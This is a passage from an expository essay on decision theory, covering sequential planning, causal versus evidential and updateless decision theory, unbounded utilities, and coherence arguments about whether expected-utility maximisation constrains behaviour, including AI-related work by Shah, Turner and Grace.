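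This argument assumes that her later self uses the same probabilities as the plan did. She will if she updates by conditionalisation, replacing each P(h) with P(h | o) when she learns o. Suppose instead that she is stubborn, and after two years without a sign still gives P a chance of 0.2 and M a chance of 0.1. She then values continuing at 2.5 and stopping at 1.5, so she continues. She ends up following the strategy worth 2.5 when she could have followed the one worth 3.4. *Decision Theory*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, reports a general argument of this kind from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. If an agent maximises expected utility and looks ahead, but plans to update in some other way, then in some specially contrived series of choices she takes a strategy that is certain to leave her worse off than another she could have followed.

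Her utilities must also stay the same. Suppose two years of research would make giving up so humiliating that she would then score S at −1. Without a sign she would carry on, since F still scores 0. If she foresees this, she knows that starting the research is worth 2.5 by her present utilities, because she will not stop. She would give up as much as 0.9 in utility for a contract that ends her funding unless a sign appears. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Ulysses, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast because he knows the sirens' song will change what he wants. A naive Ulysses would sail past unbound, assuming he could choose to hold his course when the time came.

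The economist Peter Hammond argued in the opposite direction, using the agreement between planning and later choice to support expected-utility theory. According to Steele and Stefánsson, he considered agents who conditionalise, look ahead and keep stable preferences, and showed that only those with preferences of the expected-utility form can always count on carrying out the plan that looks best at the start. An agent who violates independence may rank two prospects one way while they are parts of a larger gamble, and the other way once the rest of the gamble is over. Defenders of such preferences reply that she can resolve to keep to her plan. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can count on choosing against her own preferences to follow an old plan. If she values keeping to her plans, her preferences at the time should already reflect it. This seems right for the mathematician, whose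 only reason to keep to a plan is that it leads to histories she likes.

### Causes and evidence

The formula for expected utility contains P(h | s), the probability of a history given a strategy, and decision theorists disagree about what "given" means here. Suppose half of the mathematicians in her position have a talent that makes their chance of a proof 0.3, and the other half have a chance of 0.1. Her own chance is then 0.2. Suppose too that talented people are keener to try, so that four in five of those who try have the talent. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence about whether she has the talent, and puts her chance of a proof at 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. A causal decision theorist keeps it at 0.2, because trying does not give her the talent. If the probability of M stays at 0.1, an attempt that never stops is worth 3.22 on the evidential reading and 2.5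 on the causal one. If she could instead take a teaching post worth 3, the evidential theorist would advise her to attempt the proof and the causal theorist would advise her to take the post.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out both readings. With x for a hidden state such as her talent, the formulas are:

Evidential: P(h | s) = Σₓ P(h | x, s) · P(x | s)

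Causal: P(h | do(s)) = Σₓ P(h | x, s) · P(x)

The evidential and causal readings differ only in whether the choice changes the probability of the hidden state. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known case, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if it expects the agent to take a second box as well, which holds $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, and that before the choice the closed box is as likely to be full as empty. On the evidential reading, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both $11,000. On the causal reading, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, because the money is already in place and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

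Evidential theorists who evaluate a series of choices must also say what counts as evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, or skip the doctor and perhaps meet a kitten. An agent that conditions on its entire plan treats the fact that it would not pet the kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next act goes to the doctor. In the model of world histories, the agent conditions on whole strategies, so on an evidential reading it skips the doctor. This seems to be a mistake, since planning not to pet kittens does not remove the parasite. The causal theory has only one version, because it does not treat the agent's own future acts as evidence about hidden states.

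Everitt and colleagues judge each theory by how much utility its agents end up with. The evidential theory does better in Newcomb's problem, and the causal theory does better when the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten, so they regard neither theory as the final answer. For most of the mathematician's decisions, the two theories lead to the same choice, because no hidden factor influences both her choice and her success.

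### When the best plan is not the best later act

A predictor can also make the best plan differ from the one backward induction gives. The average split into separate parts because what followed one observation did not depend on what she would have done after another. That independence holds for conjectures, which are not affected by anyone's plans. It fails in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*.

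A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. In Wei Dai's version, from *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent starts with $100 and its utility equals its final balance. If the predictor is never wrong, a plan to pay leaves $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. A plan to refuse leaves $100 either way. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $100, so an agent that reasons by backward induction refuses. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both causal and evidential theorists would refuse at that point, although beforehand both would see the value of agreeing to pay.

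Dai treats the world as a program that runs the agent's decision procedure, and gives the agent a utility function over the program's execution histories, which are complete records of how the program runs. When an input arrives, the agent chooses the response with the highest expected utility across all the runs, including those in which that input never occurs. Dai's agent therefore pays on "heads", because paying costs $100 in one run and brings $10,000 in the other. Even a weak predictor is enough, as long as it is more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment for an agent that pays than for one that refuses.

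An agent that never updates can still learn from experience, as Dai shows with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent gives the probability that the ball will be red. After one red ball, its best answer is 4/9, as conditionalisation also gives, because that answer affects its score only in the runs where the first ball was red.

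*Updateless Decision Theory* records a fault that Dai later found in his own procedure. The procedure chooses an output for one input at a time, so it sometimes fails to coordinate. Suppose two copies of an agent are labelled 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one answers "yes" and the other "no". A copy that considers only label 1 has no reason to prefer either answer. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version that calculates the expected utility of every strategy, meaning a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. The agent adopts the best strategy once, never revises it, and looks up its output for whatever input arrives. In this example, one of the best strategies maps 1 to "yes" and 2 to "no".

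Whether the agent should pay is disputed. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises a related theory that judges a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agents who have it. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, yet almost everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. The paper argues that it is still rational to take both. On its account, the people who take one box are richer because the predictor gave them more to choose from, not because they chose well. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* defends the updateless recommendations as a way of cooperating with one's past self rather than as a theory of rational choice.

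The dispute is over whether someone who has seen heads should still give weight to the histories in which the coin landed tails. Dai's agent does, because its utility function covers every run, including those it knows it is not in, so paying is worthwhile for it. An agent that cares only about the history it is living through loses $100 by paying, and the argument shows at most that it would have been wise to commit itself before the toss. The expected-utility formula ranks strategies in advance and ranks the plan to pay above refusing, but it gives no reason to keep to the plan afterwards.

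### How many strategies are there?

Suppose the agent chooses between two acts at the start and again after every observation, and each observation has two possible results. After n observations it could have seen any of 2ⁿ sequences, so up to that point there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 situations in which it must act. A strategy picks one of the two acts for each situation, so the number of strategies is 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

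| Observations | Situations | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 128 |
| 3 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 4 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 9 | 1,023 | a number with 308 digits |

The mathematician makes one observation but has five distinct plans instead of eight, because the four that begin with teaching all lead to the same history.

Backward induction takes far less computation, since it needs only one comparison in each situation, or 1,023 comparisons for nine observations. But the number of situations doubles with each observation. If she got one piece of news a month for ten years, there would be about 2.7 × 10³⁶ situations, so a human would have to simplify. Savage's small worlds are simpler because they leave out most of the observations.

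### Histories that never end

If histories can go on for ever, there may be no best strategy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can claim a reward once, at any step it likes. Claiming at step t earns 1 − 1/t, so waiting until step 2 earns 0.5 and waiting until step 100 earns 0.99. Whatever step the agent picks, it would have earned more by claiming one step later, but if it never claims, it earns nothing.

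Their remedy is to require a continuous utility function, which means that as a history unfolds, the range of utilities it could still end up with narrows to a single value. This requirement is unrelated to the continuity axiom for lotteries. The example violates it because an agent that has not yet claimed could always still earn either nothing or close to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal strategy exists whenever the utility function is continuous and the agent has finitely many possible actions and sensory inputs at each step. Continuity is sufficient under these conditions but not necessary. Demski's agent, which gains 10 if it ever pushes a button and loses 10 otherwise, has a discontinuous utility function but still has an obvious best strategy, which is to push the button now.

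Wyeth and Hutter use this condition to generalise AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner that maximises its total reward. They replace the reward with any continuous function of the whole interaction history, the record of what the agent does and perceives. This record is narrower than a world history because it omits whatever the agent never perceives. Continuity also excludes some understandable wishes. If the mathematician wants nobody ever to find a flaw in her proof, no finite stretch of an endless history can confirm that her wish is fulfilled.

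An AIXI-like agent faces a further difficulty because the probabilities it assigns to the possible next inputs may add up to less than one. It considers every program that might be generating its inputs, including some that eventually stop producing anything, and no algorithm can exclude all of these. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as a chance of death, in which case the utility function must also assign values to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance of what comes next, and they explore a rule that assigns the missing probability in whatever way is worst for the agent.

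The choice between these readings can change what the agent should do. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half as much with each step that passes. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the risky strategy is worth 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step, the lowest reward possible. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, though they admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

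### Utilities without a limit

Unbounded utilities can make the expected utility infinite even when every history is finite. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the player gets a history with utility 2ⁿ. Each possible value of n therefore adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit.

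A player who accepts this result should give up any history in the mathematician's table for a ticket to the game, or even for a one-in-a-billion chance of a ticket, since a billionth of an infinite value is still infinite. This violates the continuity axiom, under which getting the proof for certain must be better than a small enough chance of the ticket with F otherwise. Expected utility also fails to rank the game above a version that yields one unit less in every case, though that version is plainly worse. If utilities have no lower limit either, the average may not exist at all. Suppose the player gains 2ⁿ when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ when n is even. The terms of the average are then +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and their running total never settles.

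The problem arises even if nobody offers such a game. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment, with a computable lower limit on each probability. Its utility function is computable and unbounded, and depends only on its sensory inputs. He proves that every strategy then has infinite or undefined expected utility. The proof constructs a series of environments whose utilities grow faster than any computable function. The probabilities cannot shrink fast enough to compensate, so infinitely many terms in the average are at least 1. Roughly speaking, a short program can describe an enormous number, and lengthening the program a little can increase that number far more than it reduces the program's probability.

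The proof does not cover utility functions that depend on events the agent does not perceive, as the mathematician's does, though de Blanc thinks it might extend to some of them. He also suggests considering fewer environments or using certain uncomputable utility functions, but the simplest remedy he mentions is to bound utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for example, gives every interaction history a utility between 0 and 1. Hibbard also proposes using only finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. With finitely many histories the average always exists, but a remote chance of one enormous utility can still outweigh everything else in it.

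An upper bound on the value of histories prevents this, but it also makes the agent refuse some gambles however large the prize. Suppose no history could be worth more than 20 on the mathematician's scale. Teaching is worth 2 and failure 0, so she would not give up the teaching post for any gamble that had less than a one-in-ten chance of success and otherwise ended in failure. A higher bound would lower that threshold but not remove it.

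A bound on utility is harder to accept when lives are at stake. Suppose an agent values saving n lives at 20 × n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches 20. A million lives are then worth about 19.98 and two million about 19.99. The agent would rather save one million for certain than save two million with a probability of 99.9 per cent and nobody otherwise. Someone who finds that preference indefensible can raise the bound or make utility approach it more slowly, but with any bound the same preference recurs at some larger number of lives.

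## Whether the model rules out any behaviour

A bound limits how high utilities can go, but it doesn't restrict which histories get the high ones. If we can choose the utilities freely, we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility, so we can't predict what a person will do just from knowing that she is a maximiser.

Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, used this point against the argument that any sufficiently intelligent machine must maximise expected utility and will therefore pursue goals in dangerous ways. In a world without chance, an agent's strategy leads to a single history. If that history has a utility of 1 and every other history 0, the agent has done as well as it could, whatever it did. If chance plays a part, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent always follows its strategy and 0 to all others. The strategy then has an expected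 utility of 1, which is the maximum.

The mathematician's worst plan was to start the research, stop after two years if a promising sign appeared, and carry on if none did. With the utilities in her table, its expected utility was 0.6. It becomes the best plan, with an expected utility of 1, if the histories in which she stops after a sign or carries on without one have a utility of 1 and all others have 0. Researching to the end then has an expected utility of 0.6, and stopping after two years in either case has 0.4. The plan that used to be best, at 3.4, now has 0, as does teaching from the start.

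An agent can fit the model without wanting anything in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Shah's examples include a robot whose motors follow a random number generator and an agent that always takes the option labelled "A".

Two other methods give the same result. A utility function that gives every history the same number fits any behaviour, since every strategy maximises it. An observer who doesn't know what the agent believes can also keep an ordinary utility function and adjust the probabilities to fit the behaviour. For example, if the mathematician stops after a promising sign, the observer might suppose that she thinks it is a bad one.

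### Places and journeys

Suppose a woman in San Jose pays $50 to go to San Francisco, then $50 to go to Oakland, then $50 to return to San Jose, and repeats the circuit forever. She seems to prefer San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If so, her preferences violate transitivity, and she loses $150 each time without anyone having to trick her.

But she may care more about travelling than about where she is. If she prefers a life spent going round the cities to a life spent in any one of them, the fares are the price of the life she likes best, and her ranking of lives can be transitive. Or she might want to be in San Francisco in the first hour, Oakland in the second and San Jose in the third. A money pump must leave its victim worse off by her own ranking, so we can't conclude from the fares alone that she is in one.

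An observer will never see her faced with exactly the same choice twice, either. When she returns to San Jose, she is older and poorer, and she remembers the trip. Transitivity is a condition on how she ranks many histories, only one of which she lives through.

The axioms still have content. They apply to a person's comparisons between lotteries over histories, and most of these comparisons are hypothetical. Suppose she considers three complete histories and, on reflection, prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Her preferences are inconsistent, and she cannot fix this by adding detail to the histories, because they already include everything. Shah's construction shows that her actual behaviour can never reveal such a cycle. This is a problem for someone who wants to predict or interpret her, but much less of one for her, because she can ask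 herself what she prefers.

### Counting only the final state

The most direct remedy is to restrict what utility can depend on. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, proved a small theorem about agents whose utility depends only on the final state of the world. His setting involves no randomness. At each step the agent sees the complete state of the world and picks the next state from those it can reach. An earlier state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can still reach from it.

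If an agent's optimal strategy ends in state A from a situation where it could have ended in B, then A must have at least as much utility as B. If the same strategy ends in B from another situation where it could have ended in A, then B must also have at least as much utility as A, so their utilities are equal. Likewise, all the states in a longer cycle of such choices must have equal utility.

If these ties connect all the final states, the strategy is optimal only for a utility function that gives every final state the same number, and every strategy is optimal for that function. If the ties leave two or more separate groups, the agent's choices between groups contain no cycle, so we can number the groups in an order that agrees with those choices. This gives a non-constant utility function that the strategy maximises. The theorem therefore identifies exactly which strategies could be aimed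 at some final states rather than others.

This applies to the traveller when she has one move left and can stay where she is or go to either of the other cities. Her rule takes her from San Jose to San Francisco, so ending up in San Francisco must be at least as good as ending up in San Jose. By the same reasoning, Oakland must be at least as good as San Francisco, and San Jose at least as good as Oakland. All three are therefore equally good, so she cannot be travelling in order to end up in a city she prefers.

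If the final state also includes her money, we can show that she is making a mistake only by assuming that she would rather have the $150. Her choices require each of these outcomes to be at least as good as the one before it: ending in San Jose, in San Francisco with $50 less, in Oakland with $100 less, and in San Jose with $150 less. A utility function can satisfy those conditions if she likes having less money.

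Wentworth's theorem also requires us to know her whole strategy, including what she would do in cities where she never makes her last move. It rules out behaviour only if different paths can lead to the same final state. If she keeps a diary that nobody can alter, only one path leads to each final state, and her goal could be to end with a diary that records a thousand laps. Memories and physical traces can have the same effect. Wentworth warns that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state.

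The restriction also excludes wishes that the model was meant to include by treating whole histories as outcomes. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, but no single state of the world has to contain the evidence that this happened. A pianist who wants to play a whole piece would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. Wentworth holds that coherence is always relative to a particular kind of outcome, and that it is a substantive constraint when an agent acts now to affect outcomes of that kind much later. He does not claim that everyone cares only about final states.

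A result by the AI researcher Alex Turner shows how much depends on this choice. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, so do the preferences we get by swapping the labels on the outcomes. Turner asks what proportion of these relabellings make a given act the best one. Suppose an agent turns left or right, then turns left or right again. Turning left first leads to the same town whichever way the agent turns second, while turning right first lets it choose between two other towns. If utility attaches to the final town, and no two towns have equal utility, turning right first is best in two-thirds of the relabellings, because two of the three towns lie that way.

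If utility is assigned to the agent's complete record of actions and observations, there are four records to rank: left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right. The first two count separately even though they end in the same place. Two records begin with each turn, so each first turn is best in exactly half of the relabellings. Turner concludes that coherence over interaction histories gives no information about what an agent will do. Coherence over states of the world can be evidence that an agent will stay alive and keep its options open, but only if the relabellings are about equally likely, which is an assumption about where preferences come from that the axioms don't include.

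### Ignoring differences and counting bits

A second remedy keeps whole histories but groups together those whose differences nobody could care about. Suppose a robot twitches in a random sequence. No person or animal is likely to care whether it twitched in that sequence or another equally random one, and no selection process is likely to favour one over the other. If we count both sequences as the same outcome, they must have the same utility, so we can no longer assign 1 to what the robot did and 0 to everything else.

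This deals with the robot but not the traveller, since some people do enjoy going round in circles on trains. That seems right. But the grouping relies on a claim about what minds like ours could care about, or could be shaped to care about. The axioms don't support this claim, and they allow an agent to care enormously about the exact pattern of static on a television.

A third remedy is to require the utility function to be simpler than a list of the behaviour it explains. Suppose that once a day for ten years, the robot randomly either twitches or stays still. Recording what it did takes about 3,650 yes-or-no answers. A utility function that rewards exactly that sequence must contain all those answers, so it explains no more than the list does. But the mathematician's desire to prove the conjecture can be stated in one short sentence, and together with her beliefs it accounts for thousands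 of things she does, from the books she borrows to the invitations she refuses.

How simple a description is depends on the language it is written in. Translating from one general-purpose programming language into another adds at most a fixed length, but that length may be large. Some very simple utility functions, such as one that rewards taking the option labelled "A", don't correspond to anything we would call a goal. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one explanation of a person's behaviour to another, but it gives her no reason to change what she wants, and she is not irrational just because her values are too complicated to summarise.

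AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and asks what happens to an inconsistent agent that becomes more coherent. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. Grace expects it to settle on a rate of about twelve, not to start valuing the exact sequence of trades it has been making. Its new preferences will resemble the old ones, but it will waste less and so will usually pursue ordinary goals more effectively.

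This is plausible for creatures that start with ordinary wants. But the pressure works only if the agent can notice the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, can change its preferences, and does so in response to the loss. The traveller might instead conclude that losing $150 a lap is fine, since she was happy with each fare. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Her argument gives reason to think some behaviour is less likely, but it relies on assumptions about how preferences change that aren't part of the axioms.

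### The treat and the last apple

Philosophers and economists found the same problem in ordinary behaviour. In an example the economist Mark Machina developed from one by Peter Diamond, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This preference violates independence, which implies that if giving the treat to her daughter is exactly as good as giving it to her son, an even chance of each is exactly as good as either.

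The usual reply is that the outcomes are badly described. "The son gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "the son gets the treat because his mother picked him", since only the first is fair to his sister. If a treat that follows a toss has a utility of 1.2 and one given outright has a utility of 1, for either child, then tossing the coin maximises expected utility. The longer description also explains why she refuses a second toss. Suppose the coin favours the daughter, and the son asks for another toss because his mother prefers tossing to giving the treat outright. If she cared only about who got the treat and whether a toss lay ahead, she would have to agree every time, and neither child would ever get it. She refuses because she also cares that a fair toss has already happened.

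The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest who takes nothing when the fruit bowl holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. Adding an apple seems to reverse the guest's preference between an apple and nothing. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a version in which the host eats whichever of two fruits the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple and, out of politeness, a small apple over a big one. These choices form a cycle, which disappears once "taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one" counts as a separate outcome.

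World histories include the toss and the contents of the bowl, so the model fits the mother and the guest without adjustment. It can also fit people who make the choices that Maurice Allais used against independence, if regret is part of the outcome. But these richer descriptions create comparisons that nobody can face in practice. To place "the son gets the treat after a fair toss" on a utility scale, the mother has to consider gambles in which it is the prize, including gambles that award it without the toss it mentions.

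### Broome's rule

The philosopher John Broome asks how far this kind of redescription can go. In his example, as Mamou presents it, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Staying at home therefore counts as two different outcomes, making four in all. From best to worst, he ranks them as staying at home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering. This ranking contains no cycle. But if this defence is always available, any cycle can be removed in the same way, and transitivity no longer constrains anyone's choices.

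Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another version of the rule allows any distinction, but requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes unless some difference between them makes a preference rational. Under either version, Maurice is consistent only if the appearance of cowardice is a good enough reason to care which trip he turned down. The guest's reason is politeness, and the mother's is fairness. Someone who wants to be in Oakland only in even-numbered hours, for no further reason, would probably fail the test.

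Under Joyce's rule for describing outcomes, a circumstance belongs in the description if the agent's preferences depend on it. Because this rule takes her preferences as they are, nobody can use it to fault her for caring about the wrong things. Broome's rule allows that criticism, because someone applying it has to judge which differences are worth caring about.

Many decision theorists want to avoid judging whether an individual preference is rational. They follow David Hume, who thought that a person could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being irrational. On a moderate version of this view, no preference is irrational by itself, but a set of preferences can be irrational if they conflict. Broome argues that this position is unstable. Consistency rules out no pattern of actual choices unless we add his rule for when two outcomes count as different, and under that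 rule reason forbids some individual preferences, such as a preference between outcomes that differ only trivially.

The philosopher James Dreier defends the moderate view by asking what Maurice cares about. If Maurice really cares whether he is turning down the mountains, his preferences are rational, even if others disapprove. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or doesn't care which alternative he turned down, they are irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would rather have "home when the alternative was Rome" than mountaineering, though nobody could offer him that choice.

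Mamou objects that this test picks out the wrong people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she would be homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. She may well prefer mountaineering to any kind of staying at home. If so, she fails Dreier's test, though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. In her case, Rome is the outcome that needs splitting. Dreier could test every such comparison, but then an agent would have to examine a great many impossible choices to count as rational.

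The philosopher Philip Pettit argues instead that decision theory is incomplete. People want options for their properties, such as being polite or being an adventure, and the theory does not identify those properties. He thinks decision theorists must take them from our everyday understanding of what moves people. Mamou agrees that the theory is incomplete but thinks moderate Humeans can accept this. On Mamou's view, standard decision theory assumes that the description already contains everything relevant to the agent, and a separate theory of how agents represent their choices is needed to determine whether it does.

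This answers Broome if the agent can say what she cares about independently of her choices. Maurice can be wrong about himself, or can invent the fear of looking cowardly after someone points out the cycle. In either case he has misdescribed his wants, and we can say so without a rule about which wants are reasonable. The answer doesn't help an economist who defines preferences by choices. He must either accept that consistency rules out no pattern of choices or decide for himself which differences matter.

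### How much content each use has

When used as a standard, the model rules out some behaviour because the agent's utilities are set before she chooses. The mathematician cannot justify her worst plan with a function that rewards stopping after good news, because she wants a proof, not to stop after good news. Given that want and her beliefs, the model rules out the plan, though not for someone who wants something else. With Broome's rule, the model could be used to criticise some of those other wants too, but defending the rule requires claims about what is worth caring about.

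As a description of behaviour, the model predicts nothing until someone specifies what people care about. An economist who explains the demand for insurance assumes that utility depends on wealth, and that an extra pound matters less to the rich than to the poor. A household that cared only about the serial numbers on its banknotes could satisfy every axiom and still refuse to insure its home. When a prediction fails, either the axioms or the assumption about wealth may be wrong, and the failure alone does not show which.

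A utility function is useful to an interpreter if it is short and also fits choices that weren't used to construct it. Suppose the traveller either loves trains or, in each city, starts wanting to be in the next one. Both accounts fit every lap so far. Suppose someone then offers her a free ride to the next city by car. If she loves trains, she will probably decline and pay her $50, and if she only wants to be in the next city, she will accept. If she accepts, her interpreter could still insist that she loves trains except when someone offers her a car. He can add an exception like that after every surprise, but then he won't be able to predict what she will do next.

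## When the value of a life is a sum over its moments

Economists who want predictions from the model have to restrict the utility function, and a common restriction is that a history's utility is a sum. They divide the history into periods, give each period a value and add up the values, often with less weight on later periods:

V(h) = Σₜ δᵗ · r(t)

Here r(t) is the value of what happens in period t, counting from zero, and δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, each period counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before it. If δ is 1, all periods count equally. A utility function of this form is additive over time.

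The view that a good life is a sum of good experiences combines the claim that only experience counts with the claim that value is additive over time. A person can hold either claim without the other. The mathematician could use an additive function that gives a high value to the year in which she proves the conjecture and a low value to a year in which she wrongly thinks she has. Someone else might care only about how her life feels and still want the feelings to improve as she gets older. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi rejects the claim about experience because people want real accomplishments as well as pleasant states of mind, but this leaves open whether the value of a life is additive.

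### What a sum requires

If utility is a sum over periods, how two versions of one period compare cannot depend on the other periods. Replacing a dull March with a pleasant one must add the same amount to utility whatever happens in February and April. Economists call this separability.

The mathematician's table is close to additive. She scores ten years of teaching (T) at 2 and ten fruitless years of research (F) at 0, so if all years count equally, a year of teaching adds 0.2 more than a fruitless year of research. The history in which she gives up research after two years and teaches for the other eight (S) would then score 1.6, and she gives it 1.5.

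Discounting could explain the gap. If each year counts for about 6 per cent less than the one before, the two fruitless years come early, when years count most, and S comes to 1.5. Or she may take off 0.1 because she dislikes changing course. To find out which, we can ask her to score eight years of teaching followed by two fruitless years of research. If she discounts, she will say about 1.7, because the bad years now come last. If she takes off 0.1 for any change of course, she will say 1.5 again, and no discount factor fits both answers.

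If the value of a life is a sum over its periods, then the value of a gamble also can't depend on whether the good periods come together in one possible history or are spread across several. Suppose a life has two halves, each worth 1 or 3, and someone multiplies the two values instead of adding them. She always prefers a better half, whatever the other half is like. But for her, an even chance of two good halves or two bad ones has an expected utility of 5, while an even chance of good-then-bad or bad-then-good has an expected utility of only 3. Each half has an even chance of being good in both gambles, so someone who adds the values gives both gambles 4.

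### Koopmans on impatience

The economist Tjalling Koopmans worked out which preferences lead to a discounted sum. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he considers programmes of consumption that go on for ever and shows that a few simple postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of them.

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five postulates. Continuity means that a slight change to a programme changes its value only slightly. Sensitivity means that a change in the first period alone can change its value. Non-complementarity means that the comparison between two first periods does not depend on what follows, and the comparison between two futures does not depend on the first period. A fourth postulate requires a best and a worst programme. Stationarity, the most disputed, means that if two programmes begin with the same period, deleting it and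 moving everything else one period earlier does not change their ranking. So someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner version of the result. Besides stationarity, their main condition is that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later ones. Stationarity then extends this independence to every later pair of neighbouring periods, since we can delete shared opening periods until the pair comes first. They also correct a mistake by Koopmans, who had not noticed that applying his axioms to every possible programme forces utility to be bounded. They allow unbounded utility by considering only programmes whose discounted sum is finite.

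Write (a, x) for a programme that starts with a and continues with x. Under these conditions its value takes the form

V(a, x) = r(a) + δ · V(x)

Applying the same rule to x, and then to what follows, produces the discounted sum.

The discount factor δ has to be below 1 because the programmes never end. Without discounting, a programme worth 1 in every period has an infinite total, and so does one worth 2 in the first period and 1 afterwards. The first period would then make no difference, which violates sensitivity. HET Website draws an ethical dilemma from this, since a planner who doesn't discount could justify destroying one generation for a tiny gain that lasts for ever, while a planner who does could justify damage whose effects come millions of years later. But a life of eighty years has a finite total even when δ is 1, so the argument from infinite totals gives people no reason to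 discount their own old age.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that stationarity is easy to confuse with consistency over time. Suppose a woman has always given half weight to the years from sixty onwards. She would rather have 1.5 units of pleasure at fifty-nine than 1 unit at fifty-eight. If we delay both by a year, she prefers 1 unit at fifty-nine to 1.5 at sixty, which count for only 0.75. Her preferences violate stationarity, but she never changes her mind as she ages. By contrast, most people who choose one apple today over two tomorrow, but two apples on day 31 over one on day 30, will probably change their minds and want the single apple when day 30 arrives. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, observed violations of stationarity led economists to develop other models, including hyperbolic discounting, in which people are most impatient about short delays.

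None of this shows that a rational person's utility function must be additive. Becker and Boyd, who study growth models without this assumption, write that additive utility dominated their field because it simplified the mathematics, and that economists set aside the question of whether it was plausible.

### Can rewards express every goal?

Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by collecting numerical rewards, also build goals out of sums. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals can be expressed this way. It represents a goal as a preference ordering of lotteries over finite interaction histories, and adds a fifth axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's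 four. The fifth axiom requires that putting the same event t at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by some factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which is the same for every pair of histories.

Suppose t is a year of committee work and γ(t) is 1. Then an even chance of "committee work, then the proof" or "teaching" is as good as an even chance of "committee work, then teaching" or "the proof". Either way, she has a half chance of a year on the committee, and she doesn't mind whether it delays the proof or the teaching.

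The theorem is that a preference ordering satisfies the five axioms if and only if its utility function has the form

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every event t and continuation h. Part of the proof is short. Give the empty history, in which nothing happens, a utility of 0. By the fifth axiom, u(t, h) must exceed u(t) by γ(t) times the amount by which u(h) exceeds 0. If we call u(t) the reward r(t), the formula follows.

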